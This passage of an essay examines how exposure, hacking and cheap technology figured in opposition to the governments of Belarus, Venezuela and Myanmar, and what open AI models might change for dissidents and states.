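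The Record's 2022 profile, *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*, describes the founders as a handful of people from technology companies who had to learn hacking from scratch. Most members live abroad. In the summer of 2021, the group described itself as a small core with 10 to 15 volunteers. A year later, a member told Gallagher (2022), in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries*, that the group had about 60 people, only about ten of whom hacked. Most of the others wrote software or analysed stolen data. According to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, by early 2024 the group had 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers, with enough money from donors for some to hack full-time.

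All these numbers come from the group, and nobody outside it can count its anonymous members. A security researcher considered whether a foreign government might be behind the group, but thought it looked like a genuine grassroots effort.

### The police and passport records of 2021

The group began by defacing government websites and showing footage of police violence on the sites of state television channels. In July 2021 it announced that it had broken into the Interior Ministry's network and copied the national passport database, traffic police records, video from police drones and recordings of tapped phone calls, including calls between police officers.

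Journalists tested the hackers' claim about passports. Current Time's *Seeking Change, Anti-Lukashenka Hackers Seize Senior Belarusian Officials’ Personal Data* reports that the broadcaster gave the hackers the names and birth dates of two Belarusians who had agreed to take part. Within minutes, the hackers sent their full passport details and, for one of them, four photographs that had never appeared online. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* reports a similar test on a DW staff member, in which the hackers' copy contained the same typo as the real passport.

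The phone calls were harder to check. In one, a man the group identified as a senior Minsk police officer orders a subordinate to seize and beat people sitting on park benches. The Washington Post received samples and a list of about 10,000 calls but could not confirm who was speaking, according to its report *How Belarus’s ‘Cyber Partisans’ Exposed Secrets Of Lukashenko’s Crackdowns*, which the opposition site Charter 97 republished. No Belarusian official had publicly disputed the recordings.

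About fifteen amateurs had exposed a great deal, but they had help. They told the Post that disaffected members of the security forces had assisted them, and that police officers who had resigned over the crackdown had helped identify one of the voices.

### What other people did with the data

Many of those former officers belonged to ByPol, a group of exiled Belarusian police. They knew how the ministry worked, so they could authenticate and explain the files. They also built a face-recognition system from 10 million stolen passport and driving-licence photos and used it to identify suspected spies and officers filmed attacking protesters.

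This is the clearest use of AI in the case, and it depended much more on the stolen photos than on an unusually good model. If such a system wrongly matched one face in a million, a search of 10 million photos would turn up about ten innocent people along with the right one, so somebody would have to check employment records or ask a former colleague before calling anyone a spy.

In November 2021 the hackers obtained records of everyone who had crossed the Belarusian border in the previous 15 years. In 2022 Bellingcat, an investigative group, used these records to help expose a Russian spy who had posed as a Latin American jewellery maker. Journalists also used leaked mortality records to show that tens of thousands more Belarusians had died of Covid-19 than the government admitted.

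The effect on sanctions is less certain. ByPol wanted evidence to persuade foreign governments to punish officials. The Daily Swig's *‘Belarus Cyber-Partisans’ say they gained access to all entries in and out* calls the earlier leaks instrumental in justifying sanctions. But the article names no sanction that depended on them, and Western governments already had plenty of public evidence of beatings and arrests.

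The data also covered millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The group promised to keep these people's data encrypted and offline, but a Ukrainian hacker who admired the operation worried that fraudsters might obtain it.

### The railway in 2022

In late January 2022, as Russian troops arrived in Belarus for what Moscow called an exercise, the group encrypted some of the state railway's servers and databases. It said it had left the safety systems alone. It offered to hand over the decryption key if the government released 50 political prisoners who needed medical care and allowed no Russian troops in Belarus, according to bne IntelliNews. The government met neither demand, and Russia invaded Ukraine a month later.

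The attack certainly happened. The railway blamed "technical reasons" when electronic tickets became unavailable, as Global Voices (2022) reported, and in March it was opening 50 extra ticket offices while it restored its systems. The attack's effect on the Russian army is much less clear. A former railway employee who works with the opposition told Gallagher that it didn't stop Russia's operations, but that together with ByPol's physical sabotage of the tracks it disrupted military transport for a week in March. Gallagher could not verify this. Even if it is true, nobody can say how much of the disruption the hackers caused and how much was caused by the people who set fire to equipment.

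### Operations since then

The group has since turned increasingly against Russia and has passed stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence. It also claims it broke into the network of the Belarusian KGB, the state security service, in 2023. Its spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that a leak of 40,000 messages sent to the KGB had affected dozens of the agency's foreign recruits, a claim only the KGB could confirm.

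Two later attacks had effects that outsiders could see. In July 2025 the group and Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, attacked the Russian airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel more than 100 flights. On 1 November 2026 the same two groups said they had wiped servers at Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, after six months inside its network. *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Rosstat admitted the attack but said it had found no evidence of leaked or damaged databases. The groups claim to have taken figures on Russian military deaths, which would matter a great deal if they were published and confirmed.

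Confirmation of the Cyber Partisans' attacks sometimes comes from the Russian side. In autumn 2026 the Russian security company Solar blamed the group for a break-in at an unnamed healthcare organisation. *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group then admitted it, named Moscow's health department as the target and said getting in had taken little effort. The group also claimed to have access to hundreds of other systems in Russia and Belarus, but there is no outside evidence for this.

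### How the government responded

In August 2021 Lukashenko told officials to go back to paper if they could not secure their computers. A court banned the group as extremist the next day, and in November the Supreme Court declared it a terrorist organisation and made it a crime to belong to the group or to ByPol. Russia's Supreme Court also banned the group in July 2026.

The hackers' anonymity has protected them, so the government has punished people whose names it knows. In February 2024 a Minsk court sentenced Aliaksandr Azarau of ByPol to 25 years in his absence, and five other former officers to 11 or 12 years each, according to RFE/RL. Pozirk's *Five dissidents given lengthy prison terms in absentia* reports 12 years each for the alleged administrators of the Black Book of Belarus, an online project that used the leaks to name abusive officers. In October 2026 another court sentenced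 three people in the "ByPol case" to between 17 and 25 years, according to Radio Svoboda's *У Білорусі трьох фігурантів «справи BYPOL» засудили*.

Exiles can ignore a criminal sentence while they stay abroad, but their families often can't leave. Security agents searched the home of Azarau's mother, and police visited people who had telephoned her. Sabotaging the railway by hand was even more dangerous. In April 2022 the government announced that it had shot and arrested four men it suspected of damaging train equipment, and released a video of them lying injured on the ground.

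Lukashenko won a seventh term in 2025, in an election the opposition called a farce. He was still in office on 25 November 2026, when the state outlet SB News reported on his latest interview in *Lukashenko*. Belarus had 887 political prisoners that September, according to ABC News' *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions* (2026).

According to the same report, Lukashenko freed 250 prisoners in March 2026, five times as many as the hackers had demanded, after the United States agreed to lift sanctions on two state banks, the finance ministry and the main fertiliser producers. If the leaks helped bring about any of the sanctions on Belarus, they may have given Washington slightly more to bargain with. But the opposition points out that the government keeps jailing people, so even these releases have not checked it.

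### Why disruption did not lead to removal

A government can survive a great deal of disruption if it can repair the damage. If hackers disable *a* important systems a year and each stays down for *t* years, an average of *a* × *t* systems are down at any time. For example, four successful attacks a year that each take a month to repair would leave an average of a third of a system out of action (4 × 1/12). These numbers are invented, but even twelve such attacks a year would leave an average of only one system down, which a ruler can tolerate if the police keep obeying.

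Lukashenko could be removed only if many of the people who obeyed him stopped. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans hoped their data would contribute to a "Moment X", a wave of rallies that would overthrow the government, and by 2022 they accepted that they also needed people who were not afraid to protest on the ground. Disrupting a railway can be a best-shot good, but removing Lukashenko was a threshold good, and the group supplied only a small part of what it required.

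The timing was also bad. The huge crowds and the resignations of officers such as Azarau came in 2020, before the group had much to contribute. By the time it published the police files a year later, the government had jailed or driven out most of the people who might have organised new protests. The files also revealed less than Peru's Kouri tape, because Belarusians had already seen the beatings in the street.

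Exposure might still have caused more officers to defect. The group told The Daily Swig that many had asked to be taken off its lists, which suggests that they were frightened, but frightened officers don't necessarily change sides. One of the group's messages warned Lukashenko's supporters that they would have to run very fast when the regime collapsed, because "no one will escape responsibility". An officer who believed that would have had a strong reason to keep the regime in power. Promising leniency to those who refused orders might have produced more defections, although victims of torture could reasonably object.

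Attacks can also make the government search for traitors in its own ranks. Shemetovets welcomes these purges because they create instability, but they may remove the people who would have defected. She concedes that Russia might send troops to save Lukashenko, so a successful uprising could depend on events in Moscow as well as Minsk.

A small group that answers to nobody can also lose public support. In March 2026 the Cyber Partisans defaced the website of the National Library of Belarus, and researchers lost access to its electronic archives. The group blamed the library's administrators for disconnecting the network in a panic, but many in the opposition were angry with the hackers.

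### What open models change

The operations of 2021 and 2022 predate today's capable models, so we can only infer what a model would have added. The group had members who already worked in technology, and it took about ten months to get from its first defaced website to the Interior Ministry's databases. A model that could explain unfamiliar systems and write code might have shortened this. It would probably help more in countries without the booming technology industry Belarus had before 2020, where a dissident group might have no programmers. However, a closed model could refuse to help, and its owner could record who had asked.

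A model would have helped even more with the stolen material. The phone recordings ran to almost 2 million minutes, or about 33,000 hours. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 17 years to hear them all. A model on the group's own computers could have transcribed them and picked out likely orders to beat people, though members would still have had to confirm who was speaking.

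If models did most of the analysis, the group could also be smaller, which would make it easier to keep secret. If each member independently had a 1% chance of being identified each year, the government would have a 45% chance of identifying at least one member of a group of 60 in a year (1 − 0.99^60), but just under a 10% chance with a group of ten. The Cyber Partisans already limit the damage from a single arrest, since members don't know one another's names and someone who writes a program may not know its target. Shemetovets has no access to the stolen data, in case someone kidnaps her.

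But the government can use models too. KGB agents have posed as computer experts to join the group, which now takes up to six months to vet a recruit. With a model, the government could pose as hundreds of applicants at once. It could also use a model to search border and employment records for programmers who left the country after August 2020, although the list would be long because so many left.

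AI should also help the state with repairs. Shemetovets claims that the railway was still using Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, so the hackers may have needed less skill than their results suggest. If a model found and fixed such weaknesses, hackers would need more skill. In the example above, if AI tripled the number of successful attacks but cut the repair time from a month to ten days, a third of a system would still be down on average.

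The evidence from 2026 does not settle which side gains more from AI. CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026) reports that in October the Russian security company F6 counted nine state-aligned groups using AI to attack Russia. CNews' *ИИ в сетевой кибербезопасности* (2026) reports that a month earlier InfoWatch, another Russian security company, judged that defenders with AI still held a tactical advantage. Both companies sell protection against hackers, and neither finding shows what a few amateurs could do with an open model. The Cyber Partisans say they broke into Rosstat even though they found it better protected than Aeroflot.

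Disruption might become more powerful if governments depend on AI. Hackers who disabled the machines that had replaced officials and soldiers could do some of what a strike does now, without persuading thousands of people to join. A government that relied on these machines would presumably protect them with its best models, while the hackers' open models would be some months behind. But the government could no longer respond to a break-in as Lukashenko did in 2021, by telling officials to go back to paper.

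## Proof of election fraud in Venezuela that did not remove the government

Venezuela's opposition published its evidence within days of the presidential election of 28 July 2024, whereas the Cyber Partisans published the police files after the crowds in Belarus had gone home. The opposition had prepared for months because it expected President Nicolás Maduro to lose and claim victory anyway. Volunteers collected printed results from more than four fifths of the country's voting machines. The results showed that Maduro had lost by more than two to one, but he stayed in power for another 17 months, until American forces seized him. His vice president then took over.

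Venezuela is the strongest case for the view that protection against a tyrant takes many people. Hundreds of thousands worked together to prove the election fraud, and even they could not force the loser out of office.

### How volunteers got the tally sheets

The government had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so the opposition ran a little-known substitute, Edmundo González. But the government had kept an unusually good voting system. A voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a slip that she checks and drops in a box. When the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet listing each candidate's votes. The sheet carries the signatures of poll workers and party witnesses, a QR code containing the same numbers, and a security code that would change if anyone altered the record. Each party's witness has a legal right to a copy.

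*On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) explains why an authoritarian government would install such a system. Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, introduced it in 2004, when he was winning real majorities and wanted to be able to refute accusations of fraud. In 2024, the same system produced the evidence against Maduro.

According to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*, the opposition had 90,000 party representatives, about three for every voting machine. Workshops taught them to stay beside the machine until it printed the tally sheet, take their copy and scan its QR code with a custom app, which immediately sent the numbers to campaign staff. Other volunteers carried the paper sheets by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat to places with scanners. Miami Herald's *Inside the Venezuelan opposition's effort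 to prove Maduro lost the presidential election* gives a total of 600,000 volunteers in groups of ten, but that figure comes from Lester Toledo, an opposition strategist.

Only one person had to get the sheet from each machine, so the task was a best-shot good within a polling station. If three representatives each had an independent 43% chance of getting it, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time (1 − 0.57³). The 43% is invented, but the example shows how spare volunteers could make up for a lot of obstruction.

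The volunteers could not have overcome an order that every soldier obeyed. Toledo told the Miami Herald that about 90% of them reported at closing time that the government had told election workers not to print the tally sheets. After tense arguments, soldiers of the national guard let most volunteers take the sheets home anyway. If Toledo is right, the proof also depended on thousands of soldiers who did not belong to the opposition but were willing to follow the election rules.

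### Just enough sheets

Shortly after midnight the National Electoral Council announced that Maduro had won by 51.2% to 44.2%. It published no results for individual machines and blamed a cyberattack, then cancelled three audits that could have tested this excuse.

The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) analysed the opposition's tally sheets, which by 1 August covered 24,533 of 30,026 voting machines, or 81.7%. González had 7,156,462 votes on them (67.1%) and Maduro 3,241,461 (30.4%). The missing machines had 3,576,544 registered voters, fewer than González's lead of 3,915,001. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%.

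It was a close thing. Let *s* be the share of registered voters whose machines' sheets the opposition holds. On the sheets it had, González led by about 0.22 votes per registered voter. To rule out a Maduro victory under the most extreme assumption, the lead has to exceed the number of voters at the missing machines:

0.22 × *s* > 1 − *s*, which gives *s* > 0.82.

The opposition had 83%. Proof of this kind was a threshold good, and it took roughly 24,000 sheets.

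Under the less extreme assumption that turnout at the missing machines was 60%, as it was elsewhere, the threshold falls to 73% of voters. A small team could have learned who won by drawing a random sample of a few hundred machines, but the sample would have convinced only people who trusted that team. The other volunteers made it possible to prove the result to people who did not trust the opposition.

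One insider with access to the results might have replaced them all. The voting machines sent their results to two computing centres in Caracas, and on election night only three officials could see the totals, according to the Carter Center. If one of them had leaked the complete file, anybody could have checked it against a few hundred paper sheets. None of them did, and an opposition can't count on a leak.

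### Who checked the sheets

The government called the opposition's tally sheets forgeries. The Carter Center examined original copies and found the right security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the opposition's data with photographs of 100 randomly chosen sheets and found no discrepancies. The Associated Press made its own count and, PBS reported, could read 96% of the published images. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found every security feature on a small sample of the sheets but did not check the vote totals. The panel's four election specialists knew of no other contemporary democratic election in which the authorities had announced a winner without publishing results.

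Other evidence came from videos people took of poll workers reading out results on election night. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports that these videos generally matched the sheets, apart from small differences often due to human error.

According to Kronick, the opposition could have faked its data only by rigging the voting machines' software, and thousands of government witnesses would have had to keep quiet about it. Those witnesses were entitled to the same tally sheets, and officials kept the forms recording poll workers' hand counts of the paper slips. By late August, nobody had produced a credible sheet that contradicted the opposition's.

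Maduro gained little from the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. It is much harder to dismiss 24,000 tally sheets than to call one tape a deepfake, and his own supporters held copies of the sheets. Voters could also enter their identity number on the opposition's website and see the sheet from the machine they had used. Even friendly governments in Brazil and Colombia asked Maduro to publish the official sheets.

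Publishing the evidence took far fewer people than collecting it. The campaign built the websites, and a handful of programmers, some of them abroad, copied everything to other servers in case the government blocked the originals. Any one of those programmers could have kept the scans public. Publication was therefore close to a pure best-shot good, but it depended on the volunteers who had collected the evidence.

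An open AI model would have added little to this work. Phones could already read the results without mistakes from the QR codes, and a model couldn't have stayed in a polling station until eleven at night and refused to leave without a copy of the tally sheet. It might have helped read some of the 4% of images that the Associated Press couldn't.

AI could have helped the government more, by producing thousands of realistic false sheets. Kronick warned that officials could fabricate numbers that no statistical test would catch, and recommended demanding the handwritten forms as well. But the opposition published first, so any forgery would have contradicted genuine sheets that people had already copied around the world.

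### Newsreaders whom the police could not arrest

Journalists who reported on the fraud were in danger. *Venezuelan journalists use AI to avoid government scrutiny* (Rueda, 2024) reports that the authorities arrested 11 media workers in the month after the vote, and that more than 60 websites of news organisations and human rights groups could be opened in Venezuela only with special software. Many reporters stopped signing their articles.

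In August 2024 Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, and a group of Venezuelan outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"). Two AI-generated presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"), read the news in short videos. Human journalists wrote the scripts, and about 20 independent news sites posted the videos on social media. Connectas's director, Carlos Huertas, said the group had made AI the "face" of its information to protect colleagues who were still working (Reuters, *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown*, 2024).

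AI kept the police from using presenters' faces to identify whom to arrest. It did not find sources, check facts, or hide a reporter from neighbours who saw her asking questions. The project shows that AI can keep journalism going during a crackdown, but there is no evidence that it changed what the government did.

Making the presenters did not require an open model, since many companies sell such videos as an online service. But for a journalist who might face a terrorism charge, the privacy of running a model on her own computer could be an important advantage.

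### Arrests and a third term

Protests began as soon as the council declared Maduro the winner. UN Geneva (2024) reported that, by the government's own figures, police detained more than 2,000 people in the first week. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025) puts the final toll at 25 deaths and more than 2,220 detentions, including at least 218 children and adolescents. Terrorism courts held mass hearings by video, one with 103 defendants. Police also took people from their homes for attending a protest or criticising the government online, in what the government called Operation Tun Tun ("knock knock").

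González fled to Spain on 8 September 2024, and Machado went into hiding. Maduro began his third term on 10 January 2025, and the UN investigators recorded 84 more detentions around that date. Prosecutors claimed that 2,006 prisoners had been released by March 2025, although the human rights group Foro Penal could count only 1,399. Those released had to report regularly to a court and were not allowed to talk about their cases.

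In the May 2025 parliamentary election, Maduro's alliance took 256 of 285 seats. The council again published no breakdown of the results, and this time nobody else could supply one, because most of the opposition had boycotted the vote and parties without candidates had no witnesses to collect the tally sheets. The method that exposed the 2024 fraud works only if people still think it is worth taking part in an election that the government may steal.

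All this happened even though Venezuelans had something close to common knowledge that Maduro had lost. They could see the tally sheet from their own voting machine, and they knew that their neighbours could too. But the opposition lacked people with weapons or legal authority who would act on the proof. Maduro controlled the courts, and in August the Supreme Court confirmed his victory after examining documents that nobody else could see. Many soldiers had let volunteers leave with the tally sheets, but that was far less risky than disobeying an order to arrest protesters.

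### How Maduro lost power

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas with 150 aircraft, and American special forces captured Maduro and his wife. Two days later both pleaded not guilty in a New York court. CFR's *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* (2026) lists drug and weapons charges, none related to the election.

Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, became acting president. According to Michigan Public (2026), President Trump said that the United States would "run" the country until there could be a proper transition, and that Rodríguez would cooperate. The rest of the old leadership also remained, Reuters reported on the day of the attack in *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026). González, whom Washington had recognised as the winner of the election, did not become president.

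Rodríguez was supposed to serve for 90 days, but in late October 2026 she was still in office and had not called an election, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). Machado had slipped out of the country the previous December to accept the Nobel Peace Prize, and tens of thousands of people greeted her when she returned. A few days later Rodríguez promised an election but gave no date. She said that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the process, and described herself as the right person (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026).

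The tally sheets probably made the American attack easier to justify, because they had discredited Maduro's claim to be an elected president, but it is hard to argue that they caused it. Several of the experts CFR consulted thought that Trump mainly wanted access to Venezuela's oil. An intervention to enforce the election result would presumably have put the winner in office, whereas this one removed Maduro and left most of his government in place.

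### Why information often stops short of action

Most Venezuelans already wanted to know who had won, but people in other countries may not look for what their government hides. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Some students got 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship. Others got the tool and four months of encouragement, through newsletters about articles on blocked news sites and quizzes with small cash prizes. Control groups got no access.

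Nearly half of the students who got only the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Students who were also encouraged to read the news read much more of it and continued after the prizes stopped. They became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy, and more of them planned to leave the country. But they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet.

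Something similar could happen with an uncensored AI model. A student who downloads one to help with coursework could learn from it about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but only if she asks. But elite students in a growing economy are an unusual group, and demand for censored information can change quickly in an emergency. Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues found in 2022 that people in China evaded censorship much more during the first Covid-19 outbreak. Many who got past the filters to read about the virus also read about political subjects that the government had hidden for years.

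Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied what Chinese censors seem to fear. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Posts that criticised officials, even viciously, were no more likely to be removed than posts that praised them. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might lead people to gather in the streets, and removed them even when the writers supported the government. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the researchers wrote their own posts for 100 sites and got similar results.

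The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky pointed out in 2019 that the government had invited some of the surviving criticism by asking for public comment. Chinese censors also remove some criticism that doesn't call for action. But if King and colleagues are broadly right, the government can tolerate citizens knowing that an official is corrupt, as long as they can't organize to do anything about it. An open model can write a call to protest in seconds, but it can't keep the call online, and a call that survives still has to persuade people to come.

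Protesters may face facial-recognition cameras. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared almost three million Chinese government contracts with records of local unrest, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Places that buy more cameras may also differ in other ways, so they used the weather to test the cameras' effect, since people protest more in pleasant weather. Good weather produced less unrest where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

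The study can't show exactly how the cameras worked, whether by leading to arrests or by keeping people at home because they expected to be identified. It also covers technology from before 2020, which was far weaker than what governments can buy now. In Venezuela the police relied on informers and on reading people's online posts, and even a mediocre language model could read the posts much faster.

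### How one exposure can bring out a crowd

Exposure may not remove a ruler by itself, but it can create common knowledge, as the broadcasts in Peru did, so that fewer brave people are needed to start a protest.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why small differences between crowds can greatly change the size of a protest. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts alone, the second joins, then the third, and soon all 100 are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 1 were slightly more timid and had a threshold of 2, with everyone else unchanged, nobody would follow the first person and the protest would consist of one person.

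Suppose somebody then publishes proof of a crime, which lowers every threshold above zero by 1. The timid person now needs only one companion, so the protest grows from one person to all 100. But if arrests raise every threshold in the original crowd by 1, nobody starts. Venezuela's government responded to the tally sheets with more than 2,000 arrests in a week.

Large crowds also make each person safer. If the police can arrest 2,000 people, someone in a crowd of 20,000 has a 10% risk of arrest, while someone in a crowd of two million has a 0.1% risk. This protection weakens when the police can identify people afterwards and arrest them at home, as they did in Operation Tun Tun.

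Expecting others to protest may also not lead people to join. Davide Cantoni and colleagues tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), with about 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before a democracy march in 2016. The day before the march, they told a random selection of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They were apparently free riding again, because they felt the march could manage without them. But the march was legal and fairly safe. In a country where police shoot at small crowds, a large turnout probably matters more for people's safety, so learning that many others will come could make them more likely to join.

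Evidence from Russia suggests that being able to coordinate matters more than hearing criticism. After reports of fraud in the parliamentary election of December 2011, tens of thousands of Russians protested. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova estimated the effect of VK, a Russian social network, using the fact that it had spread first to the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder. A 10% increase in the share of a city's people on VK raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. VK made it easier for people who were already angry to find each other. It doesn't seem to have turned people against the government, since VK users were on average more supportive of the government. Putin still won the presidential election the following March.

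Exposure of election fraud has helped to remove several other governments, usually with much the same kind of evidence as in Venezuela.

| Election | Evidence | Soldiers, police and courts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1986 | A volunteer group's own count | Part of the army rebelled | Ferdinand Marcos fled |
| Serbia, 2000 | Opposition copies of local results | Most police did not resist the crowd | Slobodan Milošević conceded |
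| Ukraine, 2004 | Exit polls and observers' reports | The Supreme Court ordered a new vote | The opposition won it |
| Venezuela, 2024 | Tally sheets from 82% of machines | They obeyed Maduro | He began a third term |

The evidence in Venezuela was at least as good as in the other three countries, but its soldiers, police and judges acted differently. In each of the other three, huge crowds gathered, and enough people inside the state changed sides or refused to use force. Mass action is hardly a reliable check either. These three cases were selected because they succeeded, and Belarus also had huge crowds in 2020, but its police kept obeying orders. Erica Chenoweth found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65% in the 1990s.

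In the Philippines, about thirty computer operators did have an unusually large effect. They walked out of the official count in front of reporters because the results on the public display didn't match the figures they were entering. They showed the country that the government's own staff did not believe its numbers, which half a million volunteers with their own count could not do. But Marcos did not leave until two weeks later, after part of the army rebelled and crowds surrounded the rebels to protect them.

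The closest thing to a lone publisher in recent years is Li Ying, a Chinese painter living in Italy, who posts as "Teacher Li". In November 2022, protests broke out across China after a deadly fire in Ürümqi that many people blamed on Covid-19 restrictions. People sent Li their videos, and he published them on Twitter, where Chinese censors couldn't delete them. Protesters who got past the censorship could see that people in other cities were protesting too. Within weeks the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The virus was already spreading too fast for them to contain, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. Li depended on thousands of people to protest and film, but one person outside China kept their evidence in one place.

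Exposure can sometimes work without a crowd when it threatens minor officials. During Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, Michael Callen and James Long had letters delivered to randomly selected polling centres during voting, announcing that researchers would photograph the tally sheets the next day and compare them with the final count. They reported in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) that the letters reduced theft of election materials by about 60% and cut the votes of candidates with connections to election officials by about 25%. The officials had reason to fear punishment from someone above them. In Venezuela, nobody above Maduro could punish him, and the officials who falsified his result had more to fear from him than from exposure.

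A single defender has the best chance of making a difference just before a crowd forms, when many people are nearly ready to act. One convincing document, or one visible refusal by an insider, could then matter a great deal. But nobody can see how close other people are to acting, so a defender can't know in advance whether others will follow her.

AI surveillance could make that moment rarer. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the police could keep 99 people at home by identifying the one who would start alone and detaining her the night before. A model could look for such people by searching messages for the angriest and bravest, and the ruler would lose little if it were wrong about many of them. An open model might help such a person hide her plans, but she can have an effect only if other people eventually see her.

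## Opposition regions in Myanmar and the spread of cheap drones

Opponents of military rule in Myanmar have soldiers, which Venezuela's opposition lacked even though it could prove that it had won. More than a third of Myanmar is outside the army's control. The opponents took up arms after the army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters. Small commercial drones, which anyone could order online, helped them capture dozens of towns. Then the army bought drones in bulk and began to take some of the towns back.

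The war in Myanmar has killed at least 80,000 people. Cheap drones, like open AI models, are available to both a government and its opponents, though AI models have not decided the war's course.

### Who holds the territory

The older opposition forces are the ethnic armed organizations, drawn from minorities in the mountainous border regions. Some have fought the central government for decades, and many run their own weapons factories. The newer forces, most of which call themselves People's Defense Forces, formed after the coup. Many of their members belong to the Bamar majority and come from the central plains, where there had been almost no modern insurgency. Hundreds of groups take orders from the National Unity Government, a rival government that bases its claim to rule on the 2020 election, or cooperate with it to some degree.

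According to Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, the army had about 350,000 personnel and more weapons than all its opponents combined. It also had fighter jets, artillery, income from oil and gas, and thousands of fortified positions.

### An air force bought online

The new groups had very few guns and little ammunition. In late 2021 they began to attack the army with drones made for photography and farming. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, which records political violence around the world, counts more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes at over 600 places by mid-2025. The true number is probably much higher, because ACLED treats several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during battles.

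The army had used drones since 2014, but it took little interest in cheap ones because it already had jets and bought equipment through a slow, centralised system. By mid-2023 it had given up parts of the countryside and withdrawn to towns and highways. The People's Defense Forces could harass it there, but most lacked the ammunition and heavy weapons to drive it out.

On 27 October 2023, the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) launched a joint offensive in the north-east, known as Operation 1027. The three ethnic armed organizations had spent months buying drones from Chinese shops, and probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the offensive. Michaels (2023) called it the regime's worst battlefield setback in decades in *Operation 1027 reshapes Myanmar's post-coup war*. Other groups joined in, and by the end of 2024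 the resistance had seized more than 40% of the country's territory. The BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21%, with the rest contested.

Arnold considers drones essential to these victories because they let the rebels bomb fortified bases from the air. He also gives several other causes. Three years of fighting had worn the army down. The three allies were among its most competent opponents, had prepared well, and used captured artillery in their next attacks. As more groups joined in, the army had too many places to bomb at once.

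The other causes probably mattered at least as much as the drones. The People's Defense Forces had used drones for nearly two years without taking many fortified towns, and the towns began to fall only when larger, better-armed organizations attacked together. How much the drones helped also varied greatly between battles. According to ACLED, drones enabled fighters to capture the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties. At Falam, where the army kept its jammers on, the besiegers had to take the last base with small arms.

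### How the army caught up

After Operation 1027 the army copied its opponents' use of drones. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare. China helped it buy and manufacture drones, and Russia supplied more drones and advice. Some of the army's improvised drones closely resembled the resistance's, although ACLED notes that both sides may have taken the designs from the same foreign source.

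The army also installed better jammers at almost all its major bases to cut the radio link between drones and their pilots. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to the jammers.

China restricted exports of drones and their parts in late 2024 at the request of Myanmar's army. The price of an agricultural drone in Myanmar rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250 in 2025 because of these restrictions, border closures, inflation and a weaker currency. An analyst quoted in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* thought China had slowed the supply but not stopped it, since buyers could still look for parts in southern China's electronics malls.

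The same article gives ACLED's monthly figures for drone strikes, which show how quickly the advantage disappeared.

| Month | By the resistance | By the army |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | more than 130 | 5 or 6 |
| February 2025 | fewer than 40 | nearly 50 |

The resistance's share of drone strikes fell from about 96% to less than half in 13 months, and it has probably fallen further since. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) reports 40 strikes by the army and 12 by the People's Defense Forces up to 25 February 2026.

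### Jets, conscripts and Chinese pressure

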